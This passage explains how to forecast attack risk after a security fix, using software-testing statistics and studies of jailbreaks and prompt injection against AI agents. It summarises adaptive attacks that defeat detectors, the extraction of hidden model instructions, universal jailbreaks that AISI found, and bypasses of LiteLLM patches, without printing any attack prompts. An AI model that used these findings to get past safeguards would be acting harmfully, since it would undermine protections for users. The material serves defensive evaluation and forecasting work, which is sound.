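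Marcel Böhme applied this to software testing in *STADS* (2018). The observations are inputs from a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many generated inputs, and the species can be kinds of error or paths through the code. Suppose 2,000 inputs reveal 12 different errors, five of which appear only once. The chance that the next input reveals a new error is about 5/2,000, or 0.25%. That chance falls as testing continues, so another 400 inputs should reveal at most about one new error.

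The method also works when testing has found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes one. Suppose testers have run a million inputs, and 50 paths were each followed by only one input. The chance that the next input follows a new path is then about 1 in 20,000. If the paths already seen are free of errors, any remaining error must lie on a new path, so the chance that the next input exposes an error can't be higher than that.

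The 0.25% figure is valid only if the inputs are independent draws from the same source. It applies to an attacker who picks inputs the way the fuzzer does, not to one who studies the code and aims at a weak spot.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Fixing one flaw makes an attacker's search noticeably harder if the program has ten flaws, but barely harder if it has thousands. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla argued that the evidence didn't show much improvement from finding and fixing flaws. He could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for a long time. He saw no clear decline in that rate for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. He did see one for Red Hat 6.2, but other factors might have explained it.

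Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. Rescorla's database didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered the code, so they traced each one through the project's history. They counted related flaws reported within a few days of each other as one. Of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 had already been in the first version they studied. People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. (The two halves add up to one fewer than the total.)

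One of the seven reliability growth models they tried fitted the data. By its estimate, more than seven years of fixes lowered the rate of reports on the old code from 0.051 a day to 0.024. Under the rate formula, that cut the chance of at least one new report within 30 days from 78% to 51%. In this model, each discovery lowers the rate by the same percentage, about 0.9% here. So even in a case that supports the view that flaws are sparse, any single fix barely changed the rate.

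The model also implied that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 unfound. That estimate is shaky, because six other models didn't fit the data and the one that did, Musa's logarithmic model, in its standard form has no upper limit on the number of flaws.

A greater weakness is that Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found in *Software Security Economics* that the number of security fixes in the Mozilla and Apache Tomcat projects rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. Reports can decline because flaws are running out or because researchers have lost interest, and only the first makes an attack less likely.

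New code also brings new flaws. The OpenBSD release that followed the study's starting version added or changed 420,000 lines, in which people later found 14 flaws. That is 33 flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 in the original code, although the additions included encryption software that probably attracted extra scrutiny. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 2020 and added Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but their developers were not necessarily writing more secure code.

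### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery is another way to judge density. If two independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, there are probably few left. When one finds *n*₁ flaws, the other *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*

If two searchers find 20 and 15 flaws, with 5 in common, the estimated total is about 60 (20 × 15 / 5), of which they have found 30. With 12 in common, the estimate is about 25, of which they have found 23. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both searchers find the easy ones, so the estimate is usually too low.

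Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often a second party reported a serious flaw that someone else had already reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported again by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a revised version. The first version gave 15% to 20%, according to Naked Security, but some of the Chrome duplicates it counted turned out to be automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports by the same person. The revised rates may be too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is public. Records also miss some rediscoveries. OpenSSL's credit only one team with finding Heartbleed, although two teams found it within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

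*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a much lower figure. It used data on 207 exploits for unpatched flaws, which a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws. The rate was below 1% for the first 90 days, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, whereas Herr and colleagues found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android within three months. After 14 years, the RAND rate was 40%, according to CyberScoop.

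The studies sampled different flaws. RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had turned into working exploits and kept secret, while the other study covered flaws that people had reported to the developer, many of them probably easier to find. Ablon and Bogart also estimated, from the 127 exploits in RAND's data whose lifetimes they analysed, that a quarter become public within 1.51 years and that the average life is 6.9 years. At a constant risk, that means 13% to 17% become public each year. The sample leaves out exploits that stopped working because the code had changed, so this range isn't directly comparable with the 5.7%, but the gap between the two studies may be smaller than their headline figures suggest.

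Neither study measured how often attackers secretly find a flaw that a researcher later reports. If that rate is near 13%, about seven in eight fixes for researcher-reported flaws remove a flaw that attackers hadn't found, and the forecast should fall only slightly. It should fall further when the developer learned of the flaw from an attack, because at least one attacker was using it.

AI tools may be changing these rates. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security reportedly identified the faulty code behind four of six flaws later fixed in one release of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. That overlap of two-thirds is far above any rate in the table, though six flaws in one program are a very small sample. If attackers and defenders find similar flaws because they use similar tools, each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has also found.

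Better tools also make discoveries less surprising. Suppose they raise the chance of finding a flaw in the first week from 10% to 60% if there are few flaws, and from 80% to 99% if there are many. The Bayes factor then drops from 8 to 1.65, and the forecast after the fix is 28%, just below the original 30%, instead of 40%. This assumes that the tools don't change the chances of an attack, but they may if attackers have them too.

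### What carries over to AI models

Formulas based on fault counts are hard to apply to jailbreaks, because it isn't clear what counts as one flaw. Suppose 2,000 random attempts produce 12 successful jailbreaks. If testers treat each different wording as its own flaw, all 12 have appeared once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt finds a new flaw is 0.6%. If they sort the same jailbreaks into four techniques, only one of which appeared once, the estimate is 0.05%. Both estimates are correct, but the first is for new wordings and the second is for new techniques. A forecaster who wants to know whether attackers will find another technique after one is blocked needs the second.

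Retraining breaks the assumption that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, because it adjusts the whole model and can reopen a jailbreak that an earlier version resisted. In the repair formula, *r* may therefore be large. For the worst-case bound, it is safest to count only the testing done since the last retraining. With 20 weaknesses and 1,000 days of hostile testing, the bound was 0.0074 successes per day of effort. If only 30 of those days came after the latest retraining, the bound rises to 0.25, or more than seven successes in a month, which is too high to be useful.

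People searching for flaws also choose where to look. For example, an estimate based on FAR.AI's random attempts to attack Grok 4.5 would have greatly understated what FAR.AI's specialist could do.

The reasoning about few flaws or many needs none of these assumptions. It requires only a judgement of how likely the discovery was in each case, and the effort behind it is a good guide. Suppose skilled testers find a jailbreak once every 1,000 hours on average if a model has few weaknesses, and once every 100 hours if it has many. When the first find comes after *T* hours, the Bayes factor in favour of many is

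10 × exp(−0.009*T*)

The forecast after the fix depends heavily on *T* if the odds were even beforehand and the chances of an attack are the same as in the first example.

| Hours of testing before the first find | Bayes factor for many weaknesses | Forecast after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 41% |
| 256 | 1 | 23% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 5% |

If testers took ten hours to find the jailbreak, the forecast probability of an attack rises from 30% to 41%, despite the fix. If they took 500 hours, it falls to 5% instead, mostly because they found nothing else in that time.

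## What tests after a fix can and cannot show

After a fix, developers usually test the system again, and the best result they can announce is that no attack succeeded. How much that result should lower a forecaster's probability of an attack depends on how many attempts the testers made and whether their attacks could have found a route that still works.

### Zero successes

By the retry formula, *n* independent attempts with a success rate of *p* all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

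*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a fix blocks all 300 attempts in a test, the attack's success rate could still be 1%. This figure comes from the rule of three, which approximates the upper 95% confidence limit as 3 divided by the number of attempts. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes another 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The bound is cautious. A best estimate also depends on what the forecaster believed before the tests. Someone who thought every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should now expect a rate of 1/(*n* + 2), or 0.33%, and put the chance that 300 more attempts include a success at 50%. Someone who expected a rate of about 1%, with most of the probability close to zero (a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9), should put that chance at about 7%.

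A test with no successful attacks is weaker evidence that a fix works if the attack rarely succeeded before the fix. Suppose testers make 50 attempts and all fail. If the fix did nothing, the chance of this result would be 0.5% for an attack that used to work 10% of the time and 61% for one that used to work 1% of the time.

The attempts also have to be independent. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 operating a computer, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. Without that scenario, the test would have had no successes in 2,600 attempts and an upper bound of 0.12%. When attempts on the same target tend to succeed or fail together, *n* is closer to the number of targets than to the number of attempts. With no successes in 13 scenarios, the upper bound on the share of scenarios where an attack can succeed is 21%.

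Scoring errors can raise the upper bound further. If the judge misses a quarter of successful attacks, about the share that FAR.AI's automated judge missed, then 0 recorded successes in 300 tests is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.3%.

### A clean test as evidence

The rule of three covers only attacks like those tested. A forecaster usually wants to know whether any working route remains, and for that question the important number is *q*, the chance that the test would have found a route if there was one. As long as the test never reports a route that doesn't exist, Bayes' rule gives

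odds after a clean test = (1 − *q*) × odds before it

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a working route remains after a fix. The chance of an attack by the deadline is 50% if one does and 5% if not. (These figures are invented.)

| Chance that the test would find a route | Probability that a route remains | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 60% | 32% |
| 30% | 51% | 28% |
| 90% | 13% | 11% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 6% |

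Two clean tests that each had an independent 30% chance of finding the route would lower the probability to 42%. If both teams worked through the same public list of attacks, the second test would add no information, and the probability would stay at 51%.

Testers rarely publish *q*, but a forecaster can estimate it from how similar tests performed on systems later found to be breakable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how *q* grows with the length of a test. The researchers put three secrets in a model's hidden instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and used the replies to plan the next round. Five defences failed, with near-complete leaks in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277.

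A test of 25 rounds would therefore have missed all five breaches, while 50 rounds would have caught two and 100 rounds three. If 40% is a fair estimate of *q* for a 50-round test, a clean result lowers the 60% in the example to 47%. Five breaches is a small sample for that estimate. A short test could still have given a warning, because all five defences had leaked at least fragments of the instructions within 25 rounds.

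### Replayed and adaptive attacks

Testers can replay a fixed list of known attacks or adapt the attacks to the new defence. Replaying takes little effort and gives comparable results across versions, so it is a good way to check that old attacks stay blocked. But it has been a poor predictor of what an adaptive attacker can do.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Against two defences that change the instructions given to the model, a benchmark's standard attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of test cases, while adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded in more than 95%. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist known attacks. They also got past three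 of four separate detectors more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

They also measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. An automated attack on one design that depends on a hidden check succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. A fix that relies on secrecy may therefore give little protection.

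More than 500 people joined a contest to break the defences by hand. Together they succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. If *q* is 69%, a clean result from that search would lower the 60% in the example to 32%.

These results overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, access to the detector's confidence score. They tested whether each defence could fail, but did not measure the resources needed to break it. They acknowledge that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

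In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with prompt injections, mostly found on live websites. They tried each original injection once on 1,024 tasks, then let an automated attacker revise it after each failure, up to 64 attempts in all. Depending on the agent, attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks on the first attempt and 30.66% to 95.41% within 64 attempts.

Some of that rise could come from the extra attempts alone. The third column of this table shows the most that 64 attempts with the original injections could have achieved, calculated with the retry formula.

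| Agent | Original, one attempt | Original, 64 attempts (upper limit) | Revised, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |

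For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the revisions must account for much of the success. Each model's single-attempt rate rests on only five or six successes, but even if Kimi's true rate were twice as high, repetition could account for at most 53%. For Sonnet 5 and Flash-Lite, the effects of revision and repetition can't be separated using these figures, although the effect of repetition is probably well below its upper limit.

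The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. When the attacker wanted a particular answer, Sonnet 5 gave it on 40.6% of tasks, but when the attacker wanted a change, for example to a file, Sonnet 5 made it on only 7.9%. A forecast about stolen or altered data should use the 7.9% figure.

A high average success rate for adaptive attacks does not by itself show that adaptation helped. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs, averaged over ten defences for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also read the page's code. But non-adaptive attacks had already succeeded in at least 87% of runs against most of these defences, about as often as with no defence, so the rate had little room to rise.

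Adapting the attacks made a clear difference against a few defences. Against a detector called SnapGuard, the attacks' success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one kind of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other. The initial rates were low partly by luck. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and plain borders in the test screenshots triggered that check. A replayed test can't show whether a defence recognises attacks or reacts to something else the test pages have in common.

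Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from 91.5% and 87.0% on the two kinds of agent to zero on both. The starting rates are for a fixed set of attacks, so the zeros don't show how the retrained detector would do against an attacker who adapts again. Blocking every page would also reduce the success rate to zero, and the retrained detector raised false alarms on between 39% and 77% of harmless pop-ups, compared with about 1% or less before.

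### Defences that held

Two studies found defences that an adaptive attacker didn't break. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent checks every action an AI agent attempts against a set of permissions. A language model writes the permissions, and ordinary software enforces them. The adaptive attack targeted the language model. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, averaged over three runs.

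| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace row can't show whether the defence works, because the attack never succeeded there even without one. Leaving it out raises the averages to 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, but the adaptive attack still succeeds less often overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that changes meant to get past the permissions also made the agent less likely to obey the attacker. A real attacker who noticed this would go back to the standard attack on Slack. Using the better attack for each application would give an average of 4.8% with workspace included, so 2.6% is too low an estimate even for an attacker with only these two methods.

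With the defence in place, the agent completed 27% of ordinary tasks while under attack, down from 45%, so some attacks may have failed only because it was getting less done. Narisetty and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, not peer-reviewed, and limited to one small model and one family of adaptive attacks. Their company also builds security tools on this approach. However, Progent's developers had earlier reported similar attack success rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, with different adaptive attacks and a stronger model.

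The other defence that held was an output filter in the study by Deep and colleagues. It blocks any answer that contains text from the hidden instructions. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though they describe six runs of 5,000, which would be 30,000. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02% for 15,000 attacks or 0.01% for 30,000. But the program that scored the attacks also looked for exact text, so *q* was zero for leaks in other words, because both the filter and the scorer would have missed them.

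Deep and colleagues also tested all the other defences together without the filter, and no attack extracted an exact secret. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, and an exact secret scored 0.30. That combination therefore succeeded too, although they conclude that only the filter worked. They work for or with a company that sells tests of this kind, which is a reason to check their conclusions against the data.

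Progent and the filter, like CaMeL, use software outside the model to enforce a rule, so persuading the model isn't enough to break it. Fixed rules can still fail, though. The first of Deep and colleagues' defences to fail used fixed patterns and a language model to screen incoming messages. That approach requires predicting what an attack will look like, which is hard because an attacker can word a request in endless ways. The defences that held check for a forbidden result, which a developer can define much more precisely.

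That explanation is plausible, but the studies don't prove it, because the defences that held also faced weaker tests. Nobody tested Progent in a contest with 500 people or against an attack with as much computing power as Nasr and colleagues used. For now, a forecaster can reasonably trust a defence like Progent more than a detector with the same test score, but only to prevent the results its rule forbids.

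### Tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The safety report for GPT-5.6 contains a clear before-and-after result for a jailbreak fix. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then measured the share of cybersecurity exercises in the CyberGym set that an attacker could complete with the best jailbreak.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
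| Best jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so the drop to 10% and then to zero was due to the safeguards. OpenAI says the last figure is "for this attack". The test replayed a jailbreak that the engineers already had when they designed the mitigations, so it is good evidence that they blocked that jailbreak but very weak evidence about others.

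The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was looking for other jailbreaks at the same time. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in each of several rounds of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI changed the system in response to its reports. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each one that AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

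If testers have found a jailbreak in each of *k* rounds, and we have no other information, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another in the next round at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Three such rounds, for example, would give 80%. This forecast is rough because each round followed a new set of fixes. AISI's expectation is better evidence than the formula, because its testers know how hard the last jailbreak was to find.

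Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it applied, and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The results are therefore strong evidence that working jailbreaks remained, but weaker evidence of how soon an outsider would find one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 95% chance that a universal jailbreak remains and, if one does, a 20% chance that a hostile group finds it before the deadline (these numbers are again invented). The chance that such a group has a universal jailbreak by then is 19%. Better safeguards could greatly lower the 20% even if the 95% stayed the same.

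According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the previous model, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version AISI received had a configuration problem, so AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. A forecaster should treat this as an announced fix with no public retest and keep some probability that it did little.

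### Hours needed to find a jailbreak

Even when testers break every system, an increase in the time they need can show progress. Davies reported in December 2025 that this time had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in AISI's own tests. The 10-minute break used a public attack that his team already knew, so part of the 40-fold increase may be because reusing an attack is faster than inventing one.

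The time also varied within a single model, from about five hours for certain biological requests to about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Across developers' latest models, it ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards and sees only a weak link between the gains and a model's capability.

If an attacker has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of searching and needs *h* hours on average, the rate formula gives a probability of 1 − exp(−*t*/*h*) that they succeed within *t* hours. The last column assumes an attacker who is 20 times slower than AISI, and the factor of 20 is invented.

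| Time the attacker will spend | Average of 10 minutes | Average of 7 hours | Average of 140 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.8% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 8 hours | Almost 100% | 68% | 6% |
| 40 hours | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 25% |

The averages are very uncertain, and Davies calls the measure rough. Under the same assumption, if a single search took seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about two hours to more than 11 days.

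The six hours for GPT-5.5 are weak evidence that progress has stalled since then, because the requests and the testers' access may have differed, and Davies says his team's methods improve whenever the defences do. A constant time could mean that both sides improved at the same pace, in which case an attacker without the newer methods would need longer than before.

Earlier tests can also fail to predict how well a system will resist new attack methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack defeated a classifier system against which over 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one fully successful attack.

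### What a test report needs to state

A forecaster can use a test result only if the test report gives enough detail to estimate *q* and to apply the result to real attackers.

| What the report should state | Why the forecaster needs it |
|---|---|
| How many different attacks and targets there were, and how many attempts at each | To calculate the upper bound and judge whether the attempts were independent |
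| How the same attacks did without the fix | To confirm that the test could have detected a success |
| Whether testers could change their attacks after seeing the fix, and for how long | To estimate *q* |
| What testers knew and saw, and whether the developer could ban them | To adjust for what real attackers can do |
| What counted as a success, and how many successes the judge missed | To correct the measured rate |
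| How often the fix blocked harmless requests | To tell a precise fix from one that blocks nearly everything |
| Whether the tested version is the one in use | To know whether the result applies at all |

The report should also cover the whole system, because results for one part can mislead. Chen and colleagues tested whether models followed injections while doing a task and, separately, whether they could identify injections when asked to look for them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it as an attack in the separate test. A high detection score therefore cannot replace a measured attack success rate.

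Counts of blocked requests are hard to interpret without the total number of harmful requests. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. That could mean the share of harmful requests blocked rose from 1% to 10%, so 90% still get through, or from 9.9% to 99%, so only 1% do. The increase could also include harmless requests that the new safeguards block by mistake.

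If a notice reports only that the developer retested the fix and found no bypass, it is safest to assume that the developer only replayed the reported attack. That test provides almost no evidence about other routes.

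## How the effect of a fix changes over time

Most of the forecasts above treat the attack rate after a fix as constant. In practice it may fall slowly as users install the fix, and it may rise again when attackers find a bypass. To allow for this, a forecaster can add up the monthly rates in the rate formula:

*P* = 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ))

In an invented example, a system averages 0.10 successful attacks a month. A fix lowers the rate to 0.02, but after three months a bypass spreads and the rate rises to 0.06.

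| Length of forecast | No fix | Fix, if the first drop lasts | Fix, with a bypass after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 months | 26% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 6 months | 45% | 11% | 21% |
| 12 months | 70% | 21% | 45% |
| 24 months | 91% | 38% | 73% |

After learning of the fix, a forecaster should cut the probability of an attack within one month by almost 80%, but the probability of one within a year by only about a third. A forecaster who assumes that the first drop will last will put the one-year probability at less than half of what it should be.

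When the bypass appears, forecasters should raise their forecast for the remaining nine months from 16% to 42%, unless they had already expected the bypass on that date.

Usually the forecaster doesn't know whether a bypass will appear. If there is a 60% chance that one spreads after three months and a 40% chance that none ever does, the one-year forecast is 36%. The exact date matters less than whether a bypass appears at all. If one is certain to come and is equally likely to appear in any month that starts without one, with an average wait of three months, the forecast is still 45%. Three months may be too long an estimate for a flaw that attackers already want to exploit, since the ToolShell attackers got around Microsoft's patches within ten days.

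### Slow installation

A software patch protects only the systems whose owners have installed it. If *a* is the share of systems with the patch, *e* the share of attacks the patch stops on those systems, and λ₀ the rate without it, the rate at any moment is

λ = λ₀(1 − *a* · *e*)

Cyber Security News reports that organisations typically fix just 16% of flaws a month. If owners patch 16% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month and the patch is perfect, about 59% of systems are still vulnerable after three months and 12% after a year. With a starting rate of 0.10 attacks a month, the probability of an attack within one month falls only from 9.5% to 8.8%, while the probability within one year falls from 70% to 40%. Most of the benefit therefore comes late when installation is slow, which is the opposite of what happens when attackers find a bypass.

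This calculation assumes that attackers choose systems at random. If they scan for vulnerable systems, the rate may hardly fall until few such systems are left. A company that installs the patch on the first day gets the full benefit at once, so a forecast for that company should fall much faster than one for all users.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

Attackers can compare a program before and after a patch to learn what was wrong with it. They may not need to study the code. SC Media's *BSides SF* (2025) reports that the security company Aikido used a language model to read changelogs and found more than 500 flaws in 2024 that developers had fixed without announcing them. Aikido's Mackenzie Jackson said defenders had to assume that attackers were doing the same.

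In the installation example, suppose that publishing the patch triples the attack rate on systems without it, from 0.10 to 0.30 a month. The one-month forecast then rises from 9.5% to 24%, and the one-year forecast rises from 70% to 78%, although the patch works perfectly wherever it is installed. At this pace of installation, a patch lowers the one-year forecast only if it raises the rate on unpatched systems by a factor of less than about 2.4. (The comparison is with a flaw that would otherwise have kept its old rate all year. Attackers might have learned of it anyway.)

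Hiding the fix also gives users less reason to install it quickly, because they don't know about the flaw. Of the flaws Aikido found in 2024, 67% had still not been reported months after the patch. Project Zero faces a related problem when a flaw is in a component that other companies build into their products. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains that the component's developer may have plenty of time to write a patch, but those companies then have to race to test it and pass it on. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial change to its disclosure timetable to address this.

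### Reopened flaws and growing use

A later update can undo a fix, as when the flaw in Apple's browser engine returned three years after its repair. If each monthly release has a hypothetical 3% chance of undoing a fix, the chance that at least one of the next twelve will undo it is 31%. Developers can reduce that risk by rerunning the original attack before every release.

Attacks can also increase because more people use a system once its developer declares it safe. Suppose a fix cuts the rate from 0.10 to 0.04 attacks a month, but use then grows by 10% a month and attacks grow in proportion. The rate passes 0.10 again in the eleventh month, and the probability of at least one attack within a year is 57%, compared with 38% if use had stayed the same. A forecaster should attribute to the fix only the growth that would not have happened without it. The average user's risk is still 60% lower,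 so the forecaster should adjust for growth only when forecasting attacks across the whole system.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The developer of a hosted AI model can change it for every user at once, so *a* goes from zero to one on the day of the fix. A mistake in a later update also reaches everyone at once.

The developer can even withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls, then brought it back with an improved classifier, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Nobody could misuse the model through Anthropic's service during the suspension, so its return raised the attack rate, even if the classifier made the rate lower than before the suspension.

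Open-weight models are at the other extreme, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. For jailbreaks, the problem is worse than slow installation. The owner of a vulnerable server is the potential victim and has a reason to patch it, but the person running a jailbroken model is the attacker and will keep the old copy. For people who already have that copy, *a* stays at zero. Prompt injection is closer to the ordinary software case, because the person running the model is the victim and benefits from updating it.

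### The LiteLLM flaw

LiteLLM is open-source software that connects a company's applications to many AI models and stores the access keys for those models. In April 2026, its developers fixed CVE-2026-42271, a flaw that let anyone with a valid LiteLLM key run commands on the server. The patch restricted the affected features to administrators. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's own account of a closely related flaw in the same features, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) stress that nobody could exploit that related flaw without a key.

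Then researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai showed that a flaw in Starlette, a component LiteLLM uses, could remove the need for a key. This greatly widened the group of possible attackers, although LiteLLM had not changed. On June 8, CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, 44 days after the date on GitLab's advisory, *CVE-2026-42271* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), nobody had confirmed that attackers were using the two flaws together.

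The patch was incomplete. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, reports that researchers at the security company TrendAI got around it in less than a second, which is presumably how long the attack took to run, not to devise. The version history showed that the developers had used AI to write the patch. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report that many of the AI-written patches in 1Password's test had the same weakness.

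TrendAI also examined 4,459 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet. About 2,900 (65%) ran a version older than the patch. The other 1,560 or so had the patch but were not fully protected. TrendAI's decoy systems (honeypots) recorded attackers trying to use the flaw to steal passwords and keys for cloud services.

With *a* at 35%, even a perfect patch would have cut the attack rate by only 35% if attackers chose installations at random. The next table starts from an invented forecast of 50% and shows how much installation and patch quality each change it.

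| Share of attacks the patch stops where installed | Forecast with 35% installed | Forecast with 100% installed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 0% |
| Half | 44% | 29% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

Elektroniktidningen doesn't report what access the bypass required, so it's unclear which row applies. If the bypass required a valid key, the patch may still have stopped many attackers.

Other LiteLLM flaws show how much the timing varies. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* covers one that attackers used almost immediately. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that the security company Wiz first saw attackers exploit another on July 7, ten weeks after the patch and a day before the flaw's catalogue entry. The attackers could have learned of it from the patch or found it themselves.

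Attackers keep trying to exploit old flaws after they are fixed. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports more than 2,000 requests to the lab's honeypots between April and June 2026 that followed the pattern of a flaw fixed in 2024. Most of them targeted a part of the program that the patch didn't protect. These were only attempts, but they are a reason to keep the forecast rate above zero even when a fix is old.

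STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes four complete attacks on four versions of LiteLLM. Each time a patch closed the way in, the researchers found another, using very different combinations of flaws to reach the same goal. LiteLLM's developers have since set up a private channel for fixes to the most severe flaws because, they say, a public patch can give attackers who use AI agents "an immediate blueprint" before users have had time to upgrade. If the channel works, it should shorten the dangerous period for customers with access, but others may wait longer for the fix.

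### Three measures of exploitation

Forecasters can use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to help estimate the starting rate for a software flaw. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 inputs, including data from companies that monitor attacks.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced a new version of EPSS for June 15, 2026, covering more than 318,000 flaws. The new version scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. These are the company's own figures, and they measure only ranking. A forecaster also needs to know whether attackers go on to exploit 60% of the flaws scored at 60%. Empirical Security says it improved this too, but the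 announcement gives no figure.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have definitely exploited. It gives no probabilities, and a flaw's absence from the list is only weak evidence that it is safe. Wiz saw attackers exploit one flaw on July 7, but CISA did not add it to the catalogue until September 2, eight weeks later. A forecaster whose question resolves on a KEV listing has to allow for such delays.

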